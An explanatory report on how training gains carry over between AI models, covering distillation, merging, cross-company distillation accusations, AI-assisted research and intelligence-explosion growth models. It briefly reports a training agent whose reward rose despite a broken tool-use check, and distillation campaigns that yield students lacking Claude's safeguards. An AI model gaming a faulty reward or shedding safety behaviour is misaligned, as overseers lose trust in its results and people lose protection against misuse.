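Earlier in the same project, a setting failed to carry over. nanochat originally used batches of about 500,000 tokens, a size tuned on the 12-layer model. Karpathy found that a 26-layer model did better with a million. With this change and slightly less training text, the run took about 5 per cent less time. He then added a formula that calculates the batch size from the number of layers, so that models of every size would benefit.

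Nanochat's built-in rules for scaling up help explain why the agent's changes carried over so well. The user chooses only the number of layers, and the program calculates the width, learning rate, weight decay and other settings from it. The same 20 changes might have helped less in a program that kept all its other settings at their 12-layer values as the model grew.

Karpathy reported that a second round of the search cut the time further, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. This time the agent had instructions to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, so it was partly carrying over other people's discoveries from one small model to another. Some of the changes that helped were to the architecture.

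These experiments all used models that train in two hours on eight GPUs, and the improvements may not carry over to much larger ones. Claude agents did very well on the problem of weak supervision, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Karpathy tested only one increase in size, and it would take several more to show whether the 11 per cent improvement holds, shrinks or grows.

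The agents in these examples don't get better at research as they go, because their weights stay fixed. *AI Trains AI* describes a July 2026 project by the engineer Dan Austin in which the agent does learn. The agent, a Qwen model, writes a complete plan for training a smaller model, including the data, rewards and settings. The system carries out the plan once, tests the smaller model on hidden questions, and uses the result as part of a reward that trains the agent to write better plans.

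Over 54 rounds, the agent first learned to write plans that ran without errors, and later its small models began to score higher. Part of the improvement came from starting more often with the larger of two available models. The share of plans that used the model with 1.7 billion weights, rather than the one with 0.6 billion, rose from 42 to 95 per cent. On a type of task that the agent hadn't practiced, the average score rose from 0.399 to 0.545 by round 34, then slipped to 0.492. These scores suggest that some of the agent's skill carries over to new tasks, but ten trials at each point are too few to show how much. The project didn't test the plans on models larger than 1.7 billion weights.

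The scoring program in an early version of the project also had a fault. The part that checked whether the small model used its tools, which made up 40 per cent of the reward, never registered a success. The agent's reward rose anyway, and Austin had to discard the trained agent and start again. Such a mistake takes little compute to correct with small models, but it could waste an entire training run if a developer first notices it after applying the agent's discoveries to a full-size model.

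## How AI developers carry gains from one model to the next

Companies that build large models combine several ways of carrying gains from one model to the next. Most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that release their models' weights, because they often describe these methods in long technical reports, while companies with closed models publish far less about their training.

Companies rarely describe what they tried and rejected, even in detailed reports, so it is often unclear why a company retrained a skill from scratch. Transferring the skill from the older model may have been impossible, or retraining may just have been cheaper or more familiar.

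### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek has described its main model in successive reports, covering V3 in December 2024, V3.2 a year later and V4 in 2026. It developed V3.2 by further training V3's weights. It also transferred a gain to V3 from DeepSeek-R1, a model built on V3's base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company used distillation from R1 to teach V3 to check and reconsider its own reasoning.

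DeepSeek pre-trained two new models for V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Flash has 284 billion weights and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, while V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

| Part | What V4 keeps | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | Two models, pre-trained from the beginning |
| Text | V3's collection as a starting point | More long documents, more languages, records of agents at work |
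| Vocabulary | V3's tokens, about 128,000 | A few special tokens |
| Architecture | V3's way of using only some of the weights for each token | Attention layers that compress earlier text, a residual stream four times as wide |
| Optimizer | AdamW for a few parts, such as the token table | Muon for most weights, scaled so that AdamW's learning rates still suit it |
| Fine-tuning | V3.2's procedure, with similar reinforcement-learning settings | Distillation in place of the last stage of reinforcement learning |
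| Software | V3.2's system for reinforcement learning | Support for much longer texts and many teachers |

Everything DeepSeek kept is text, code or a setting that an engineer can read and copy.

DeepSeek tested the base models of V4-Flash and V3.2 under identical conditions. V4-Flash has less than half as many weights but scored higher on 17 of 24 tests. DeepSeek credits the new architecture, better data and better training, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

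Some skills got worse between V3.2 and V4. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, V3.2 scored 63.9, V4-Flash 56.8 and V4-Pro 59.2, although V4-Pro has more than twice as many weights as V3.2. A model with new weights has to learn every skill again, and a method that is better on average doesn't necessarily improve every skill. Later fine-tuning may have made up the difference.

The new architecture would have made V3.2's weights hard to reuse, but cost may have mattered just as much. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the company's spending on reinforcement learning at more than 10 per cent of the cost of pre-training. If the share for V4 is about a tenth, then once DeepSeek has paid for new pre-training, transferring the old fine-tuning gains could save at most a tenth of that amount, and the transfer would probably be imperfect. Repeating the fine-tuning could therefore be sensible even if a transfer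 would partly work.

The old method also needed changes, because V4's training became unstable. DeepSeek found two fixes by experiment. One uses a slightly older copy of the network to choose which weights each token will use, and the other caps extreme values inside the layers. DeepSeek writes that it doesn't yet fully understand why they work, which makes it hard to predict whether they will work for the next model.

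NVIDIA also changes its methods quickly. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the company kept Nemotron 3 Super's two-stage fine-tuning on examples but substantially redesigned the training after pre-training. A few months later, the company reused one of Ultra's additions, a way of combining several specialist models, for Nemotron 3.5 Super but not for Lightning (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

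### Many specialists, one student

V3.2's last stage of reinforcement learning trained one model on many kinds of tasks at once. For V4, DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, programming or following instructions. Each specialist learns from worked examples and then goes through reinforcement learning with rewards for its own field. More than ten specialists then teach a single student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teachers score it:

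loss = sum over specialists i of [ wᵢ × KL( p_S ‖ p_Tᵢ ) ]

The weight wᵢ sets how much specialist i counts. The student is meant to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and the programming specialist on code.

Several developers adopted this approach in 2026. Xiaomi described it in January in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with twelve specialist teachers, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes one with seven. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Beam's developers point out that they could train and test each specialist independently before combining them. This convenience may partly explain the method's popularity, regardless of how it affects final scores.

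The developers differ in how much information they take from the teachers. Motif 3's student receives only the probability that the teacher gives to the token the student wrote. DeepSeek considers loss estimates from single tokens too noisy and a frequent cause of unstable training. In the earlier example with "5" and "15", the exact loss was 0.51, but a single sampled token gives an estimate of either −0.59 or 1.61, and only the average over many samples comes close to the exact loss.

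DeepSeek therefore compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Storing about 128,000 probabilities for every position would take too much memory, so it stores the output of the teacher's last hidden layer and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them. For a teacher as wide as V4-Pro, that output is 7,168 numbers per position.

It is harder to find out how much of the specialists' skill the student fails to learn. DeepSeek writes that distillation avoids most of the damage that merging weights or mixing many rewards often causes, but gives no figures. Solar Open 2's developers aimed only for the student to match their twelve specialists. They left out the extra rewards that might have let it surpass the specialists, and found that training stayed stable.

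NVIDIA is more open about losses. It reported that when it distilled specialist models into Nemotron 3.5 Super, scores on different tests improved at different speeds, and some peaked within a few steps and then fell. A developer who trains long enough to get all of the slower gains therefore loses part of the faster ones.

NVIDIA split the distillation into two stages. In one mixture, four specialists supplied 90 per cent of the training, and a frozen copy of the student supplied the other 10 per cent to hold existing skills in place. In the second stage, NVIDIA also made the target easier to reach:

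target = 0.2 × teacher's probability + 0.8 × student's current probability

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.4, the student's target is 0.5. The student moves toward the teacher gradually, which should reduce the risk of disturbing the student's other skills.

The choice of teacher can matter more than any of these details. *MOPD* (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model with two kinds of teacher: a specialist made from the same model by reinforcement learning, and the much larger Qwen3-235B. On the two tests where the choice mattered most, the student scored 51.5 and 65.3 with the specialist, but 45.6 and 51.6 with the larger teacher. With a loss that covers only the most likely tokens, the specialist's student did about as well as before, but the larger model's student fell to 0.9 and 0.4.

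*MOPD* explains that a student and a specialist teacher that started from the same model assign high probability to similar text, so the teacher's scores are informative. A less closely related teacher may give the student's text such low probabilities that its scores offer little guidance. DeepSeek-R1's Llama students show that ordinary training on written solutions can carry gains from one company's models to another's. On-policy training, in which the teacher scores text the student wrote, seems to depend more on common ancestry, but the evidence comes from one pair of teachers that also differed in size and training.

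### Merging as a head start

Cohere, a Canadian company, built its 2025 model Command A partly by merging the weights of separately trained specialists. In most of the 2026 reports, developers prefer distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) gives as a reason that merging brings less reliable gains in large language models, which is consistent with the experiments of Hitit and colleagues. The paper uses merging only to create the student's starting weights, because a merged student already behaves more like its teachers.

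*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) combines five specialists descended from one 30-billion-weight Qwen model for text and images. They cover science and mathematics, questions about pictures, reading text in images, operating a computer screen, and tasks for robots. Each specialist was best in its own field and behind the others elsewhere, which is when a developer most wants a combined model. Suppose the starting model scores 50 and the specialists score 62. If merging the specialists closed two thirds of that gap, the merged model would begin distillation as the student at 58, with 4 points left to gain.

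*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that specialists from the same base may not need distillation at all. For a layer that only multiplies its inputs by weights, the table that best reproduces two specialists' outputs has an exact formula:

W = (C₁ + C₂)⁻¹ × (C₁W₁ + C₂W₂)

W₁ and W₂ are the specialists' weights. C₁ and C₂ measure how large the layer's inputs are, and how they vary together, when each specialist answers questions in its own field. For a single weight, C is the average squared input. Suppose the first specialist has a weight of 0.9 and an average squared input of 4, and the second has a weight of 0.5 and an average squared input of 1. The formula gives (4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.82, whereas a plain average gives 0.7. The result is closer to the first specialist's weight because changing this weight would affect the first specialist's outputs more.

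The method needs only a few hundred answers from each specialist and no training. The fused model came close to each of its two sources and was more accurate than either on average. A few answers had become stuck in loops and made up a large share of all the tokens. On hard mathematics problems, the fused model matched the mathematics specialist only after the researchers removed these answers. Teachers with a different architecture or size still require ordinary distillation, so the method can't carry gains from a model like V3.2 to one like V4.

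### Training on another company's model

Some companies openly build on a rival's work. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, to fine-tune its own model, Inkling. It also describes Composer 2, from the American coding company Cursor, as "pretrained on Kimi K2.5", which presumably means Cursor started with Kimi's weights.

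Other cases are in dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic published further figures in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

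| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

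The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume activity on all 92 days. Anthropic says Alibaba used the collected reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

The same month, three US security agencies made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in an advisory. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and that the four companies did not immediately respond. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as common practice worldwide, including in the US (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry had responded similarly when US officials accused Moonshot over its newer model, Kimi K3, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce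 Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

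The counts of exchanges come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and they don't equal the number of training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. But DeepSeek's 2025 experiment needed only about 800,000 examples to give smaller models much of R1's reasoning ability, so even a small part of the alleged traffic could be enough for a substantial gain.

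The counts don't measure how much any of the accused companies' models improved. Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, thinks the concerns are largely overblown because distillation is only a small part of training. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic also says that a student model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, but that it doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic published no scores with these findings. If correct, they would fit the pattern in which general reasoning habits carry over well but behavior that rarely appears in the training text does not.

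US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that Chinese companies "can never get ahead" by distilling American models, but evidence from Z.ai suggests they may be able to catch up. Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos at hacking, and also says it saw no distillation attempts against two Mythos models. If both statements are right, Z.ai probably matched Mythos without copying it directly. It may have combined its own reinforcement learning with distillation from other models, including another American company's top model, which Anthropic says Z.ai targeted.

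### How AI helps to build its successors

AI companies also use their models to do research, which can improve the next model without copying any of the old one's abilities. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at OpenAI's public prices. Agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organization.

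Researchers still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing supply had also grown, and the company warns that overall progress probably isn't keeping pace with such measures.

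According to OpenAI, researchers design an improvement, test it at scale and, if it succeeds, build it into "a core training run". The next model therefore benefits through a change to the training method. An agent that fixes a bug in the training code helps whatever model the company trains next, even if that model has a different architecture.

OpenAI's researchers could shift a lot of their work between models. In August, new security rules restricted experiments on Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. The number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, and extra work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. OpenAI thinks researchers moved some experiments to models without the restrictions. It doesn't report whether the results from those models later held for Astra.

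Anthropic gives an example of AI work that should carry over easily. In the November investor video that Willison transcribed, the company says that connecting a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but that this year its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help, writing or adapting nearly all the kernels. Like AlphaEvolve's kernel, these kernels can serve later models. Anthropic also told investors that it expects Claude to find compute multipliers entirely by itself, but it doesn't say this has happened.

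A model that writes practice tasks or grades another model's answers both helps with research and passes on some of its abilities. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu had Claude write and solve tasks, filter training data and judge other models' answers. A model trained this way learns from Claude's judgment even if it never imitates Claude's answers. DeepSeek-V4 grades itself on tasks that no simple program can check, using written criteria and a small amount of human marking. A better grader could improve a successor's training, but it could also pass on its mistakes.

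Anthropic has treated copying and research help as separate risks. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Willison quotes, describes measures against distillation and a hidden limit on Claude's help with building large language models, such as designing chips or pre-training software. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and withdrew the policy after researchers protested. Measures against distillation can make Claude's answers harder to collect, but they can't stop a rival from using Claude to improve its training code, which could benefit models that were never trained on Claude's answers.

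## What growth models and forecasters conclude about self-improving AI

AI systems that help with research can accelerate progress only if their discoveries improve later systems. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008. They also asked who would benefit from improvements, which matters as much as how fast they come.

### The 2008 debate about sharing

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson expected many AIs, companies and people to improve together. Yudkowsky expected a single system to pull ahead of everyone else, partly because he thought AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned.

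Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that run the same code and see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". He thought that AIs with different designs would have even more trouble sharing thoughts, and that changes to their code would face the same barrier. He concluded that a self-improving AI's gains were "likely to stay local".

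He allowed some exceptions. AIs designed to share with one another might manage it, and a general insight would be easier to pass on than a learned concept. Programmers could also have a new system relearn everything from a standard set of examples, which he thought would usually be easier than importing what another system had learned.

Hanson replied that the variety of designs showed that the field was young, since new technologies tend to start in many incompatible forms and then settle on one. He added that commercial developers try much harder than academics to follow common standards. "Loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups," he wrote. He also expected AI to need a huge stock of knowledge, and thought Cyc, a project that entered facts about the world by hand, might provide a start. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding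 raw data into the right architecture.

By 2023, neural networks had won out over the other approaches, but people who went back to score Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions disagreed about whether improvements carry over from one network to another. Those who favored Hanson pointed out that researchers could adapt a language model to handle pictures, reuse one network's internal representations for other tasks, and average two fine-tuned versions of the same model. Improvements to the transformer also helped with speech, images and text. Those who favored Yudkowsky replied that companies mostly trained new models from scratch. Two language models could be trained on each other's outputs, but averaging their weights worked only if they had started from the same weights. Hanson's supporters answered that hobbyists were already using GPT-4's writing to improve small Llama models, and that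 two models trained on nearly the same text would gain little from sharing anyway.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly right, because they were talking about different kinds of gain. Hanson was right that designs would converge, and a better optimizer found at one company can help the others. Yudkowsky's apple example fairly describes the weights of two separately trained networks, although matching can now undo part of the difference. Distillation fits both views, because one system's knowledge reaches another, as Hanson expected, but the second system has to learn it again from examples, as Yudkowsky expected.

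Difficulty in sharing can slow down AI progress as a whole and still help one project to pull ahead. Suppose that in each generation the leading company adds 10 points to its lead through its own research, and its rivals copy a share s of the lead they faced before:

next lead = (1 − s) × current lead + 10

The lead stops growing at 10/s points, where s is the share of it that rivals can copy in each generation. It settles at 20 points if they can copy half and at 100 if they can copy only a tenth.

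But the same difficulty can hold back the leader, since a successor with a new architecture can't use its predecessor's weights either. Yudkowsky was picturing an AI that edits its own code, which wouldn't have this problem. A company that trains neural networks has a different advantage over its rivals, because it keeps the training code, the data and the records of failed experiments, while outsiders see only published papers and the model's answers. Secrecy may therefore help the leader more than incompatibility between networks does.

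### How retraining changes a growth model

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought worked out how retraining would affect such an explosion. It is a rough research note that he published to get feedback.

Davidson starts from the point at which AI has taken over all AI research. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, but each further improvement is harder to find. Davidson counts software as having doubled when it gets twice as much out of the same computing power. Davidson's best guess is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, but the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

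Suppose the first five doublings take a month each. The next five then take about half a month each, the five after that a quarter of a month, and so on:

5 months + 2.5 months + 1.25 months + … = 10 months

The rounds take no more than 10 months in total, however many there are, which is why such models predict infinite capability by a definite date. In reality, AI would run into some other limit first.

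A discovery about training helps only after a developer has trained a model with it. When Davidson wrote the note, training a leading model took about three months, and one to two years passed between major models. To run the whole cycle twice as fast, a company has to halve both training time and research time.

Davidson's solution is to use some of the software progress to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. Five doublings of efficiency make research twice as fast, and a sixth makes training twice as fast. The acceleration therefore takes about 20 per cent longer but doesn't stop.

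Retraining matters more in the extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would have been enough without retraining, the company now needs two. The calculation also depends on spreading the training over many chips, because a very short run leaves little time for sequential steps. Davidson says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if that isn't possible. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that research and training alternate, whereas a real company continues its research while a model trains.

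Davidson then built two spreadsheets, one with retraining and one without. Both start with an AI that has just finished a 100-day training run and can do all AI research. The company then uses the same computing power to improve the AI further. With retraining, half of the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to continued training. Without retraining, all of it goes to research, and every discovery takes effect immediately. The table gives the time in months until capability becomes infinite.

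| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In Davidson's main comparison, the explosion takes 5 months without retraining and 16 with it. That comparison uses three doublings, while the first calculation used five. In the row closest to five doublings, retraining extends the explosion from 8 months to 27. In every row, retraining with a 100-day first run makes the explosion take more than three times as long, a far bigger delay than 20 per cent.

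The two calculations differ because they assume different histories. In the first, companies shorten their training runs as research speeds up. If run length fell in proportion, a three-month run would take about nine days once progress was ten times as fast as today. In the spreadsheet, progress is already about ten times as fast, but training still takes 100 days. If the first run took 30 days instead, the delay would fall from a factor of more than three to about two. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have had a reason to shorten their runs.

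The spreadsheet version is also less strict than "retraining" suggests, because it adds new training to what the AI has already received. According to the note's table, total effective training is 2.5 times the original after 100 days and 13 times after 200. (The text beside the table says 100 times after 200 days, which doesn't match.) A company that switched to an incompatible architecture would lose the original run, which makes up two fifths of the total after 100 days but only a thirteenth after 200. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil has built a version with training from scratch, but doesn't give its results.

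Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model avoid the delay of new pre-training, and perhaps fine-tuning should count too. Davidson thinks that large gains of this kind could allow a very fast intelligence explosion even if training runs stayed long. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a related paper, lists training time and the computing needed to discover better algorithms as possible bottlenecks.

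### If part of each gain is lost

Both of Davidson's calculations assume that a better training method carries over in full, so that a method that doubles efficiency today also doubles it for every later model. The experiments on other model families and larger models give reasons to doubt this, and a small change to the growth model shows how much it could matter if part of the gain were lost.

The figure of five doublings results from two forces that nearly cancel out. Each doubling of software doubles the research that the AIs can do. It also makes the next improvement harder to find, which on its own would reduce the pace to about 57 per cent of what it was. Together they give

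2 × 0.574 = 1.149

so each doubling raises the pace by about 15 per cent, and five of them double it.

Now let q be the share of each improvement that carries over to the next model, counted in doublings. If q is 0.9, a method that made the old model twice as efficient makes the next one 2^0.9, or 1.87, times as efficient. The researchers have used up just as many easy ideas, but they get less extra research capacity in return:

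change in pace for each doubling discovered = 2^(q − 0.8)

| Share that carries over | What a twofold gain is worth in the next model | Doublings discovered before the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.74 | never, the pace stays constant |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | never, the pace falls |

In this version, losing a fifth of each gain is enough to stop the acceleration. Progress continues, but it no longer speeds up. Retraining would add roughly one doubling to the first two rows. If the pace doubles after N doublings when everything carries over, the general condition for acceleration is

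q > 1 − 1/N

If N = 2, acceleration stops once half of each gain is lost, but if N = 10, losing a tenth is enough to stop it. Partial carry-over can therefore most easily prevent the slow explosions that retraining hardly affects.

This may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a gain that fails to carry over still uses up an idea. If an AI agent finds a trick that works only because of a quirk in one base model, it has wasted its time but hasn't made the remaining real discoveries any harder to find. If all the losses are of this kind, progress is slower by a constant factor but still accelerates. A loss of a fifth would make everything take 25 per cent longer.

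The estimate of five doublings may also account for some of the loss from improvements that don't carry over. If it comes from comparing full-size models released over several years, it already excludes methods that failed to carry over. The result would then change only if the loss were greater than usual, which could happen if AI agents tested far more ideas than people do but had to test them on smaller models.

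Methods that work better in larger models, such as the transformer, raise a different problem because part of their measured gain comes from growing computing budgets, whereas the supply of chips stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare their algorithms every few months and computing doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the results much. This is a guess about what companies do internally, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

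In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss what such methods mean for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. In the formula, q would be above 1 for these methods, but the automated researchers might discard them before finding this out.

### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects growing friction to keep self-improvement from taking off. In *Lossy self-improvement*, written for Interconnects soon after Karpathy released autoresearch, he agrees that models are becoming central to AI development. But recursive self-improvement also requires each round to bring bigger gains than the last, without growing friction. Lambert thinks progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight.

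Lambert's first reason is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on test data. But a model with a lower loss isn't necessarily more useful to people, and a more useful model isn't necessarily better at designing its successor. The best human researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in fine-tuning a leading model is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, software that automatically searched for better architectures and settings, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

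This is an argument about carry-over, though Lambert doesn't put it that way. A gain has to carry over from the agent's test to a full-size model, then to general usefulness, then to better research. If 90 per cent carries over at each step, 73 per cent is left at the end (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In the version of Davidson's model with five doublings, that is already too low for acceleration.

Lambert's second reason is that extra agents help less and less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that work in parallel:

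speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

where n is the number of workers and p is the share of the work that they can divide among themselves. If p is 0.9, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one and 100 are 9.2 times as fast, but even 10,000 stay just under 10 times. The remaining tenth of the work, such as waiting for an experiment or deciding what to try next, takes as long as before.

Amdahl's law limits what a company gains from more workers of the same kind, but not what it gains from better ones. If a tenth of the work stays at its current speed, the whole can go at most 10 times faster. A new model that did that tenth twice as fast would raise the limit to 20 times. The argument from Amdahl's law is therefore strong as long as people make the key decisions and much weaker once AI makes them well. The time that experiments take would still be a limit, unless better judgment reduced the number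 needed.

The third reason is that people decide who gets computing power. Lambert thinks a company is unlikely to let AI systems run billions of dollars' worth of it entirely by themselves. He considers this a small source of friction. It depends on company policy as much as on technology, and a company might change its policy quickly if it believed a rival was about to pull ahead.

One reader replied that the improvement would come from data. Models can produce a nearly unlimited supply of mathematical problems and structures to train on, so the reader expected the best mathematician in 2027 to be an AI, with coding next and then probably physics. This is a good reply to anyone who expects training data to run out, but a weaker one to Lambert, who worries that research has no single correct answer to check.

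The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel found the progress in mathematics more persuasive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he changed his mind over three months, partly because he watched AI advance in fields where a program can check the answers and asked what that implied for AI research. Much of AI research also has checkable results, such as whether a model trains faster. Lambert accepts that AI will take over this part, including choosing settings and making some decisions about architecture. But he doubts that the same process will produce a new approach as important as reasoning models were, and success at checkable tasks can't show whether it will.

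Progress at leading companies has sped up since Lambert wrote, which is consistent with his prediction that 2026 would feel like a huge step. New tools can raise the pace once and then leave it at the higher level. Evidence of an explosion would have to come from repeated measurements showing that the pace keeps rising because of AI.

### Copies that learn at work

A model could improve itself through ordinary work as well as through research. Companies run many copies of the same model on different jobs. Suppose each copy learned from its work as a new employee does, and the developer combined the lessons. With 100,000 copies working eight hours a day, the model would gain 800,000 hours of experience daily, or about 400 working years. It could become far more capable without anyone discovering a better algorithm. This applies Hinton's point about identical copies to ordinary work.

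Much of that experience would be repetitive, since thousands of copies might answer the same customer question. But even if only one hour in a hundred taught the model anything new, it would still gain four working years of new experience a day, so repetition alone doesn't refute the argument.

A bigger problem is that current models learn very little on the job. Patel has stressed this for a year and a half. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still maintains that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He says it is totally wrong to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

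If models did learn on the job, the developer would still have to combine what they learned, and averaging their weights works badly once copies have specialized. The developer could avoid this problem by training the next model, even one with a different architecture, on records of what the copies tried and how it turned out. But customers may refuse to share confidential work, and many jobs don't produce a clear score. Tests can check a program within minutes, while a company may need a year to find out whether its business plan worked. Developers would therefore probably start by pooling what copies learn from coding and other work that gives quick feedback.

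If pooling worked well, it would support Yudkowsky's expectation that gains stay local. The company with the most users would collect the most experience, which would improve its model and attract more users. Rivals could train on that model's answers, but not on the records of how millions of tasks turned out.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The most prominent recent forecasts rely on AI research, not on copies that learn at work. They changed abruptly in November 2026, after METR reported on how quickly Anthropic was progressing. According to Patel, METR had spent three months embedded in the company.

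According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, although it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.74).

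Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, point out that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Faster employees still have to wait for experiments and share the same supply of chips.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, METR's estimate fell far outside the group's expectations. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had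 given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

The November update is mainly about a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50 per cent. All the forecasters in the group now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

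They tried several ways of estimating the date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the self-reported increase in researchers' output exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
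| Use Davidson's toy model, assuming that a software intelligence explosion happens | sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

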